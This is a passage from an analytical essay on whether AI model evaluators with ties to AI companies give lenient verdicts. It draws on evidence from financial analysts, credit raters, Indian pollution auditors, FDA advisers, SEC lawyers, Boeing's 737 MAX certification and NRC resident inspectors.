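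This makes tough decisions slightly more informative, because fewer of them are based on poor judgement. Suppose toughness is the right decision in half of all cases, half the regulators read the evidence correctly 95% of the time, and the other half do so 55% of the time. If all of them follow the evidence as they read it, 75% of tough decisions are right. If the less able regulators are instead generous in a fifth of the cases where they think the evidence favours toughness, the figure rises to 77%. But the share of cases needing a tough decision that get one falls from 75% to about 70%.

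Leaver tested the model on the state commissions that regulate electricity prices in the US. When a company's costs fall, a commission can open a review to lower its prices, or it can do nothing, which benefits the company. Commissioners with short terms should care more about their reputation, because they will need it elsewhere sooner. The model therefore predicts that longer terms lead to more reviews when costs are falling. A model in which companies bribe regulators predicts fewer reviews, on the assumption that regulators who stay longer are easier to corrupt.

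Leaver (2007), a working-paper version of the study, covers 99 companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Reviews were more frequent where terms were longer, especially when operating costs had been falling. With six-year terms rather than five-year ones, a company's chance of facing a review in a given year was about 6 percentage points higher. An extra year was also associated with savings of around $20 a year for the average household.

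The records did not consistently show whether the company or the commission had requested a review, so Leaver counted every review and adjusted for the companies' likely reasons for requesting one. The findings are strong evidence against capture by bribery in this industry but weaker evidence about cultural capture. Still, if commissioners had come to identify with the companies over time, longer terms should have led to fewer reviews.

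AI evaluators face a similar imbalance. A company can publicly dispute a false alarm about its model, and its staff know the model better than the evaluator does, but it has no reason to point out a danger the evaluator missed. The remedy is less clear, because Leaver's results favour long appointments, while Moore and colleagues want companies to change auditors on a fixed schedule so that small concessions don't build up. An evaluator on a short contract has fewer past mistakes to defend but more reason to worry about its next job.

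### What closeness can add

The case for closeness is that it helps an evaluator find problems. Moore and colleagues acknowledge the argument that people with a stake in a field often know the most about it. Many accountants, for example, said a firm with consulting ties to a client was better equipped to audit complicated accounts. Access matters too. The METR and Redwood Research staff who found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system could attack it only because OpenAI gave them access. Employees may also tell a trusted visitor about problems they would hide from a hostile one.

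Suppose the sympathetic evaluator in the 100-system example missed only 4 dangerous systems, like the neutral evaluator, while still flagging only 1% of safe ones. Its tests would have to separate the two kinds about one and a half times as well, which it could achieve by running a little more than twice as many independent trials. A system it flagged would then have a 95% chance of being dangerous, and the public would get as many correct warnings as from the neutral evaluator, with far fewer false ones. Closeness to industry could plausibly improve the tests that much if it brought access to a company's internal records, but probably not if it brought only friendly briefings from staff.

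*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992), a study of Australian nursing-home inspectors, suggests that closeness to industry doesn't always weaken an inspector's judgement. It found three forms of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with particular homes' problems in meeting standards, and not being tough. An inspector could show one form without the others, so capture was less general than capture theory predicts.

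The three forms also had different causes. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes to enforcement, while identification and sympathy were linked to hopes of a future job there. If the same is true of AI, an evaluator that hires a former company researcher faces different risks from one whose staff hope to join a company. But the study measured inspectors' attitudes, which may not predict how many faults they found.

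Closeness can even make an evaluator search harder for evidence, depending on who will read the verdict. Che and Kartik studied an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. Finding evidence takes effort, and the adviser can withhold what they find. Disagreement gives the adviser two reasons to search. Advisers who think they are right expect the evidence to persuade the decision-maker, and a decision-maker who hears nothing may suspect them of hiding something.

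The motive to test in order to persuade can be large. Suppose an official thinks a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, while an evaluator who shares the company's confidence puts it at 5%. If its tests are as good as the neutral evaluator's, this evaluator expects a clean verdict 86.5% of the time, which would lower the official's estimate to 5%. It expects an adverse finding 13.5% of the time, which would raise the estimate to 67%. On average, it expects testing to lower the official's estimate from 20% to about 14%. An evaluator who agreed with the official would expect no change on average, so it would not have this reason to test.

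The disadvantage is that such an adviser discloses less. An evaluator who set out to prove a system safe might keep quiet after finding that it wasn't. Even so, Che and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker with a wide choice of advisers should pick one who disagrees somewhat. This qualifies the earlier result that the best adviser shares the decision-maker's leaning, because that result assumed the adviser already knew the facts. A minister who trusts AI companies and appoints an evaluator who trusts them equally will get frank advice, but the evaluator will have little reason to investigate.

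## Financial analysts and credit raters with ties to the firms they judge

Financial markets let researchers test both halves of the trade-off at once. Several analysts often judge the same company, some with business ties to it and some without, so comparing their verdicts shows whether ties make evaluators more lenient. The share price shows within days how much investors believed each verdict, and later returns show whether they were right to believe it. Investors also have money at stake, unlike the students and psychiatrists in the experiments above.

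### Analysts whose bank sells the company's shares

An investment bank that underwrites a company's share offering manages the sale for a fee. The same bank often employs analysts who tell investors whether to buy, hold or sell the company's shares, and the bank could lose its client if their verdict is harsh. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, cite a policy from an internal Morgan Stanley memo: "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". They add that analysts who helped to win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who didn't.

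Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, studied 2,400 offerings of new shares by publicly traded US companies between 1989 and 1994. They matched the last recommendation before each offering from an analyst at the lead underwriter, where one existed, with one on the same company from an analyst whose bank had no underwriting tie. In the 436 pairs, 80% of the tied analysts' recommendations were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 61% of the untied analysts'. The shares that were "sell" or "strong sell" were 0.7% and 5.8%, respectively.

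Analysts with ties to a company may have softened their verdicts to please it. But a company may also choose a bank because its analyst already thinks well of the company, in which case the analyst could be sincere.

### How prices reacted to a tied "hold"

Lin and McNichols then measured how share prices moved over the three days around each recommendation, relative to companies of similar size. The table adds up their estimates for recommendations in the two years after an offering.

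| Verdict | Untied, first year | Tied, first year | Untied, second year | Tied, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | +0.9% | +1.0% | +0.8% | +2.2% |
| Buy | +0.4% | 0.0% | +0.2% | −0.1% |
| Hold | −0.7% | −2.8% | −1.0% | −3.9% |
| Sell | −0.9% | Too few | −2.5% | Too few |

A "hold" from a tied analyst lowered a stock's price about four times as much as a "hold" from an untied analyst, and more than an untied analyst's "sell" did. Investors apparently knew that tied analysts avoided the word "sell", so they read "hold" as "sell".

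This result supports the claim about sympathetic evaluators better than any of the laboratory studies. However, the analysts without ties were not neutral. They too relied on companies for information and had reasons to prefer favourable verdicts, and investors treated even their "hold" as bad news. The result therefore compares analysts who leaned strongly towards favourable verdicts with analysts who leaned that way less strongly.

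Investors also reacted more strongly to tied analysts' adverse verdicts than a higher reporting threshold would explain. Before the offerings, 20% of tied analysts' verdicts and 39% of untied analysts' verdicts were "hold" or worse. In the threshold model, those rates would make a tied analyst's adverse verdict about 1.4 times as informative as an untied analyst's, and a favourable verdict only a little over half as informative. But investors reacted about four times as strongly to tied analysts' adverse verdicts, and they did not significantly discount the favourable ones. Better access to the company could explain both differences, because it would make everything a tied analyst says more informative.

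Lin and McNichols think tied analysts deliberately avoided "sell" ratings to keep clients. If companies had simply chosen banks with optimistic analysts, they reason, investors would have discounted a tied analyst's "buy" as well as a "hold". Instead, investors reacted differently to tied and untied analysts only when the rating was "hold". The inference is weaker if tied analysts' better access masked a discount on their "buy" ratings.

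Returns after the first three days did not differ significantly between tied and untied verdicts, so there is no sign that investors had overreacted to the tied "hold". But these returns varied too much to rule out a moderate error.

### Favourable verdicts on newly listed companies

Michaely and Womack found less reassuring results for companies selling shares to the public for the first time. They studied 391 initial public offerings from 1990 and 1991, which received 214 "buy" recommendations within a year, 112 of them from the lead underwriter's analysts.

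| Average return relative to companies of similar size | Underwriter's analyst | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the "buy" | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| One year from the recommendation | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Investors seem to have discounted the underwriter's praise at the time, although the difference between 2.7% and 4.4% is only marginally significant. The shares that underwriters recommended still did about 18 percentage points worse than the other group over the year, whereas the two groups should have done equally well if investors had discounted the praise fully. One reason may be that underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, as if to prop them up.

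Lack of skill doesn't explain the result, since 12 of the 14 largest underwriters did better when they recommended other banks' offerings than their own. Analysts might still have sincerely overrated companies their own bank had brought to market. Michaely and Womack described their findings to 26 finance professionals and asked whether the cause was honest over-optimism or a strategic wish to protect client relationships. All 13 investment managers and 10 of the 13 investment bankers chose the strategic explanation. The bankers' answer is also reluctant testimony, because it made their own industry look bad, but it shows only what they believed.

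The study can't show whether criticism from an underwriter's analyst carried extra weight, because it doesn't separate the reactions to negative verdicts from tied and untied analysts. There were only three "sell" recommendations, all from untied analysts.

Michaely and Womack's finding on later returns conflicts with that of Lin and McNichols, who found no lasting difference between tied and untied "buy" recommendations. The two studies covered different companies, and a newly listed company is harder to judge than one with a trading history. Lin and McNichols also stopped measuring returns when an analyst changed the recommendation or dropped the company, while Michaely and Womack followed the shares for the full year.

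### Large investors and small ones

A market price combines the reactions of many investors, so it can't show which investors allow for an analyst's ties. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, separated investors by the size of their trades on the New York Stock Exchange. They give the details in an earlier version, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004). They treated trades below $20,000 as coming mostly from individuals and trades above $50,000 as coming mostly from institutions, such as pension funds. They worked out whether the buyer or the seller in each trade was in a hurry, then looked for unusual buying or selling pressure just after a recommendation.

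| Untied analyst's verdict | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No significant reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No significant reaction |
| Sell | Sold | Sold |

Large traders read almost every recommendation as one step worse than it sounded. This made sense, as fewer than 5% of recommendations were "sell" or "strong sell". When the analyst had an underwriting tie, large traders discounted a "buy" or "strong buy" further. Small traders took recommendations literally and did not adjust for ties.

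The small traders may not have known which analysts had ties, since that takes effort to look up, but they could still have noticed that analysts in general hardly ever said "sell". Malmendier and Shanthikumar also found that small traders paid no special attention to recommendations from brokers that never underwrote anything, whose independence was easy to see. They conclude that small investors are too trusting as well as badly informed.

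De Franco, Lu and Vasvari (2007), in *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior*, found a similar division in 50 cases where analysts' public statements differed from their private beliefs. While the misleading reports were coming out, most small trades were purchases and most large trades were sales.

Large traders sold after a "hold", but they did not sell significantly more when a tied analyst had issued it. The extra fall in price that Lin and McNichols measured therefore has no clear counterpart in the trading data. Both results may be right, because the two studies cover different companies and years, and dealers can lower a price at once without heavy selling. Still, the evidence that sophisticated investors discount a sympathetic evaluator's praise is stronger than the evidence that they give extra weight to its criticism.

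People who read AI evaluations the way small traders read analysts would underestimate the danger after both clean and adverse findings. In the example of 100 AI systems, the sympathetic evaluator clears about 91, of which 12 are dangerous. Readers who treated it as neutral would expect only about 5 dangerous systems among those cleared. They would also put the chance that a system is dangerous after an adverse finding at 67%, when it is really 91%. Mild wording makes this worse. A specialist may recognise "some capability in limited settings" as a serious warning from an evaluator that rarely criticises, while most people would find it reassuring, much as small traders saw no reason to sell after a "hold".

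Expertise may not be enough to prevent this, since the Dutch psychiatrists knew that drug companies can influence trials and still did not allow for it. Malmendier and Shanthikumar think institutions do better because their staff specialise and get frequent feedback, and because an institution that invests badly loses its clients. An official who reads system cards may specialise in AI but will seldom find out which ones were misleading.

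Public attention to the ties can also change how analysts behave. Between late 1993 and 2002, analysts whose banks had underwritten a company's shares issued only 154 "sell" or "strong sell" verdicts on such companies in the sample. Of these, 69 came in 2002, when scandals had made analysts' conflicts of interest notorious. Morgan Stanley's analysts issued 22 of them while the bank was trying to repair their reputation. Morris's model of the fear of looking biased would predict this pattern, and investors in 2002 had less reason to treat such a verdict as a sign of unusually strong evidence.

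### When the borrower pays for its own rating

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had done so four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this difference in timing to study how the change affected S&P's ratings.

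One study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. In a summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues (2011) put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, enough to reduce a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more to gain or the issuer needed a good rating more, so a general change in its methods is unlikely to explain the increase.

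However, higher ratings are not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reinterprets the same switch, finding that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those paid by investors. If so, the closer relationship may have brought better information as well as leniency.

A sympathetic evaluator can also change its behavior when it faces a competitor paid by someone else. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality…*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, began covering it. S&P's ratings then responded more to changes in credit risk. The market also reacted more to S&P's rating changes, according to the CFA Institute's digest of the study (2014). Li (2025), in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings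 and Managerial Information Disclosure*, found that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their companies.

### Whose downgrades move prices

*An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness…* (Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis, 2013) compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with S&P, Moody's and Fitch, which the rated companies pay, from 1997 to 2007. Share prices fell after downgrades by all four, but significantly more after those by Egan-Jones. If reluctant verdicts carried extra weight, prices should have fallen more after downgrades by the agencies that companies pay.

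Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in the shareholdings of mutual funds and other institutions between 1999 and 2017. In *Asymmetric trading responses to credit rating announcements from issuer- versus investor-paid rating agencies*, they report that institutions sold shares around downgrades by Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, but did not respond to downgrades by the three issuer-paid agencies. Institutions bought shares around upgrades by the issuer-paid agencies but not around those by Egan-Jones. They therefore responded to good news from the sympathetic evaluators but not to bad news, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

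The likeliest explanation is that issuer-paid agencies delay downgrades. They have a reason to wait until the bad news is widely known, but no reason to put off an upgrade. Moody's still gave Lehman Brothers a sound rating on the morning of the bank's bankruptcy in September 2008, then cut it by ten notches the same day, when the bank's failure was already public.

The 100-system example shows how much less a verdict can add when it comes late. If a neutral evaluator reports first, its finding raises the probability that the system is dangerous from 20% to 67%, or 47 percentage points. If the sympathetic evaluator then confirms the finding from the same evidence, the probability rises to 91%. The sympathetic evaluator's verdict is the stronger evidence, but it adds only 24 points because readers already know most of what it implies. An AI evaluator that waited for outside researchers to demonstrate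 a flaw before reporting it would have the same problem.

The order in which the agencies acted can't be the whole explanation. Egan-Jones's downgrades had the larger effect even when no other agency had acted in the previous month, and they still moved prices when they followed an issuer-paid agency's downgrade. Investors may have learned to expect better information from Egan-Jones, or issuer-paid downgrades may have lagged behind public news even when they came first.

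Payment by investors also may not make an agency neutral. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which the client's investment position biased participants' ratings. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that neither investor-paid nor issuer-paid ratings were stricter or more accurate overall. Compared with Egan-Jones, S&P was stricter and more accurate, while Fitch was less strict. Investors may therefore have given extra weight to Egan-Jones's downgrades partly for reasons other than neutrality.

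### Frequent verdicts and known outcomes

Investors have two advantages that readers of AI evaluations lack. They see thousands of recommendations and ratings, so they can learn that an underwriter's analyst almost never recommends selling. An AI evaluator may publish only a few reports a year, each on a different model with different tests. Investors also find out what happened to the share price or whether the borrower repaid. A model that an evaluator cleared may be dangerous without causing visible harm, and companies may fix a fault after a warning, so nobody can tell how bad it would have been.

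A few well-informed investors with a lot of money can correct a market price even if most people misread an evaluator's verdict. Public opinion has no such mechanism, so if a friendly evaluator clears a dangerous model, one expert who recognizes the mistake doesn't offset the thousands of voters who believe the verdict.

Evaluators also behave differently when their claims can be checked. Lin and McNichols found that tied and untied analysts made nearly identical forecasts of a company's earnings for the current year, averaging 7.0% and 7.1% of the share price. Anyone could compare those forecasts with the real figure within months. The tied analysts were more favourable in their recommendations and, slightly, in their five-year growth forecasts, where mistakes are harder to prove. In AI, the closest counterpart to a recommendation is a judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate,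 so a friendly evaluator probably has the most room to be lenient there.

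## Auditors, inspectors and drug advisers with ties to the firms they judge

Pollution auditors, drug advisers and safety inspectors seldom affect share prices, so research on them shows little about whom people believe. It is better evidence on premise 5, the loss of scrutiny, because researchers can sometimes remeasure the same chimney or compare two advisers who voted on the same drug. It also covers several kinds of tie, which have very different effects.

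### Auditors whom the factory hires

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had formal safeguards. An audit firm could keep a client for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently selling reports without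 taking all the measurements.

Together with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial on all 473 eligible plants in two regions. About half the plants kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
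- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the usual system, without the auditors expecting it. Those auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-checks were over the limit. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

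The table covers all the pollutants. The first two rows come from the trial's estimates, and the last two follow from them by arithmetic.

| | Usual system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit in back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit in audits | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations that audits caught, at most | 35% | 86% |
| Share of clean readings that were false, at least | 34% | 8% |

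The gap between the first two rows, which measures false reports of compliance, shrank by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant under the changed system, so the difference came from the terms on which the auditors worked, not from their character.

Plants under the changed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. That figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the practice of the regulator, which seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation,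 but ordered or threatened one of these penalties in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the changed system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. With back-checks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency so that plants would rehire them, and higher pay alone would give them more money for the same false report. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since adopted one of the changes nationally, in rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors but leave the fees to later guidelines.

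Moore and colleagues think most biased auditors are sincere, but someone who makes up a number just below a legal limit is lying. The trial therefore shows that better incentives can stop deliberate falsification. It is weaker evidence that they would correct an honest auditor who too readily accepts the client's view.

The Gujarat audits also show a limit to the value of reluctant findings. Under the usual system, adverse findings were uncommon and went against the auditor's interest, so in the threshold model each one deserved close attention. But the regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. If an evaluator clears nearly everyone, people may stop reading its reports and miss its few warnings.

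### Research that the manufacturer pays for

Drug and device companies pay for many of the trials that determine whether doctors use their products. The largest summary of how this affects results is a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. It combined 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

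Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of 100 other studies reported favourable results, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The estimate for harmful side effects was too imprecise to show a difference.

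Careless methods don't explain the gap, because the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks of trial quality, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But a company can influence the result of a well-run trial by choosing to compare its drug with a weak rival, or with a good one at too low a dose. It can also leave disappointing trials unpublished.

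There may also be an innocent explanation, since a company has good reason to pay for a large trial only when earlier evidence suggests that its drug will work. The review could not separate these causes, but one of its results suggests slanted wording. The conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own data less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83).

The degree of company involvement may also matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Here too, the difference may arise because companies share the cost of riskier trials and fund the promising ones alone.

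An AI evaluation can't be judged on technical quality alone, because a company that chooses which dangers to test for can get a reassuring answer even from honest testers with excellent methods.

### Drug advisers with shares, fees and board seats

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on a drug before approving it. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members from 1997 to 2011. The table compares the votes of members who had financial ties and members who had none. An odds ratio above 1 means the tied members were more likely to vote for the sponsor, the company seeking approval.

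| Member's tie | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|
| Any financial interest, in the sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 |
| Interests in both the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |

The Incidental Economist's *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) reports that committee members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, compared with 63% for members with an interest in the sponsor alone and 84% for those who sat only on its advisory boards.

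Members with more ties showed less bias, perhaps because an expert who advises five companies depends less on any one of them, and a vote against one may please its rivals. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) reports that members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties. Dependence on one company therefore seems to matter more than general closeness to the industry.

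Pham-Kanter could not assign ties at random, and a company may put people on its advisory board because they already believe in its approach. The same doubt arose about investment banks and their optimistic analysts. If companies do choose believers, cutting the financial tie might not change the votes, though this would not make the votes any more neutral.

Drug committees fit the threshold model unusually well, because members judge the same application at the same meeting and differ mainly in how much evidence they need. Members who served on the sponsor's advisory board voted against the sponsor about 16% of the time, compared with about 48% for members overall. At those rates, a board member's "no" is worth about 1.5k under the model, nearly twice the roughly 0.8k for an ordinary member's. Pham-Kanter did not study whether anyone gave a board member's "no" more weight.

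Two earlier and smaller studies, one commissioned by the FDA, found no significant link between ties and votes. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, describes later research arguing that the conflicts had little practical effect on vote outcomes. That is compatible with Pham-Kanter's result, because only about 13% of the members at a typical meeting reported a conflict, or one or two people on a committee of 12. Raising their chance of voting "yes" from 52% to 63% would add less than a fifth of a vote. An AI evaluation by a single organisation has no majority of unconflicted members to dilute a bias.

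The committees only advise, so their leanings matter only to the extent that the FDA follows their advice. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that from 2010 to 2021 the agency usually agreed with its advisers, and when they differed, the agency was more likely to favour approval.

### Enforcers who later join the other side

A government lawyer who prosecutes companies may hope to earn far more by defending them. This hope can make the lawyer lenient or tough, depending on what the future employer wants, though people usually assume it leads to leniency. A law firm that wants friendly access to the lawyer's old colleagues will prefer someone who never made trouble, while one that wants skill will prefer someone who has won hard cases, which gives the lawyer a reason to be tough.

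deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested the two views on the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later left for private law firms. The study used three signs of toughness: how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

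In cases involving damages, lawyers who later joined private firms had collected more than their colleagues, but their cases were no different in how likely they were to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The results were clearest for lawyers who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC, where the temptation to be lenient should have been strongest. They had been tougher on all three measures. Compared with lawyers who joined firms with a middling amount of SEC work, those who joined firms in the top quarter had collected 28% more in damages, and criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each about 7% more likely in their cases.

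On some measures, however, SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms were softer if they worked in Washington, near the agency's senior officials, or if they joined firms with many former SEC staff. Contacts should be most useful in those places. In a smaller set of cases, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private practice were neither tougher nor softer than the rest.

The records begin only after the SEC has filed charges, so they omit any investigation that a lawyer persuaded colleagues to drop. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could not easily have dropped, and found the same pattern. This check is indirect, and it is still unclear which cases lawyers never bring.

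The result was the opposite among federal criminal prosecutors. Miller and Curry (2026) studied 1,053 prosecutors and 1,588 corporate cases from 2001 to mid-2025 in *From Prosecutor to Partner*. They counted an outcome as lenient if the company avoided both a guilty plea and a trial, for example through an agreement not to prosecute. The chance of a lenient outcome was 37% with prosecutors who later entered private practice and 30% with the others. When a large law firm defended the company, fines averaged $49,000 with prosecutors who later entered private practice and $147,000 with the others.

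Miller and Curry also looked at the few cases whose defendants got different outcomes. Even there, the prosecutors who later left were about six percentage points more lenient, which makes it less likely that they had drawn easier cases. This does not show why they were lenient, since people who sympathise with companies may be more inclined to leave for private practice.

Both studies could be right. The clearest difference Miller and Curry found was in agreements not to prosecute, which companies reach before any formal charge, a stage deHaan and colleagues could not observe. A lawyer might be lenient when deciding whether to bring a case, then fight hard once it is public and everyone can watch. The smaller fines fit this explanation less well. For now, an evaluator's hope of a job in industry is a reason to suspect leniency, but not good evidence of it.

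### Boeing's deputised engineers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of an aircraft manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of a new design on the agency's behalf. They know the aircraft far better than a visiting official could, but the manufacturer pays them and controls their careers.

Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, false data from a single sensor triggered MCAS, a new automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

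The US House Transportation Committee's final report, from September 2020, shows that people inside Boeing had seen signs of the danger. In 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Earlier, in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. The certification rules assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. According to the committee, some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test but did not report it to the agency.

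In this case, the evaluators' ties to the company did harm after the fault was found. The company had the expertise and access to find it, but the information did not reach anyone with both the duty and the freedom to act on it. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the deputised employees who answered reported potential undue pressure.

One disaster can't show how much delegation generally weakens scrutiny. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, during which flying became much safer. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, and a government inspector might have missed the fault.

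### Inspectors who live beside the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead places its own employees, called resident inspectors, inside nuclear plants. Its predecessor tried this in 1974, and the NRC sent 20 resident inspectors to plants in 1978. The programme grew quickly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and every operating site had resident inspectors by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. They resemble embedded evaluators more than Boeing's deputised engineers do, because the company they inspect doesn't employ them.

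Resident inspectors live among the plant's staff, and the NRC tries to limit the effects. According to its *Resident Inspector Program* (2022), the agency discourages inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant employees. Inspectors must tell their managers about any relationships they have with people at the plant, and they can stay at one plant for no more than seven years.

Inspectors used to be limited to five years at one plant. According to NRC (1997), the rule appeared to have helped keep them objective, but the agency was already planning a trial of seven years because it also wanted to keep their experience. In an older document, the agency estimated that an inspector would lose about $57,700 on average by relocating, and it weighed the value of continuity at a plant against that of "a fresh look".

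Sending inspectors to another site for a while can provide some of that fresh look with less disruption than rotating them. NRC (2026) requires resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. It also normally allows about three months for a departing inspector to hand over to the next, so that less knowledge is lost in rotation.

The NRC's managers have to guard against excessive harshness too. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* cites industry feedback as one reason to supervise its inspectors closely. As in Leaver's model, companies are unlikely to complain that an inspector is too lenient.

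These rules reflect the NRC's fears, but they aren't evidence that the fears are justified or that the rules work. A useful test would be to compare the number of faults inspectors report in their first and last years at a plant, and to check whether the number jumps when a new inspector takes over. Without such a comparison, the seven-year limit is a compromise between two plausible worries.

### Which ties reduced scrutiny most clearly

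Being hired and paid by the firm under inspection ranks first among these ties. The Gujarat trial is the only randomised evidence here, and it showed a large effect. Both scrutiny and reporting suffered, because auditors skipped measurements and invented results. But the trial changed selection, payment and checking together, so it does not prove that payment alone would corrupt an evaluator who faced regular back-checks.

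Drug advisers who sat on the advisory board of only one company cast the most lopsided votes. This tie probably affected how readily they reported problems more than how closely they looked for them, and some of the difference may come from whom companies choose to invite. Sponsorship of medical research has a smaller effect, seen across thousands of trials. It probably comes from sponsors' choices about what to test and publish, though nobody has separated this from companies' sensible preference for promising drugs.

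Drug advisers with ties to several competing firms showed no detectable bias. Past work in private practice made no clear difference among SEC lawyers, but senior industry experience was associated with softer attitudes among the Australian nursing-home inspectors. The hope of a future job was associated with toughness in one agency and leniency in another.

The evidence is thinnest for working inside the firm, where there is only one disaster and a set of precautions to go on, and for friendship and shared outlook, which leave few records. Even the FDA has paid less attention to indirect ties than to direct payments. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that these representatives on FDA committees may belong to groups that drug companies fund. They measure how common such ties are, a first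 step towards finding out whether the ties change votes.

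## How close AI evaluators are to AI companies

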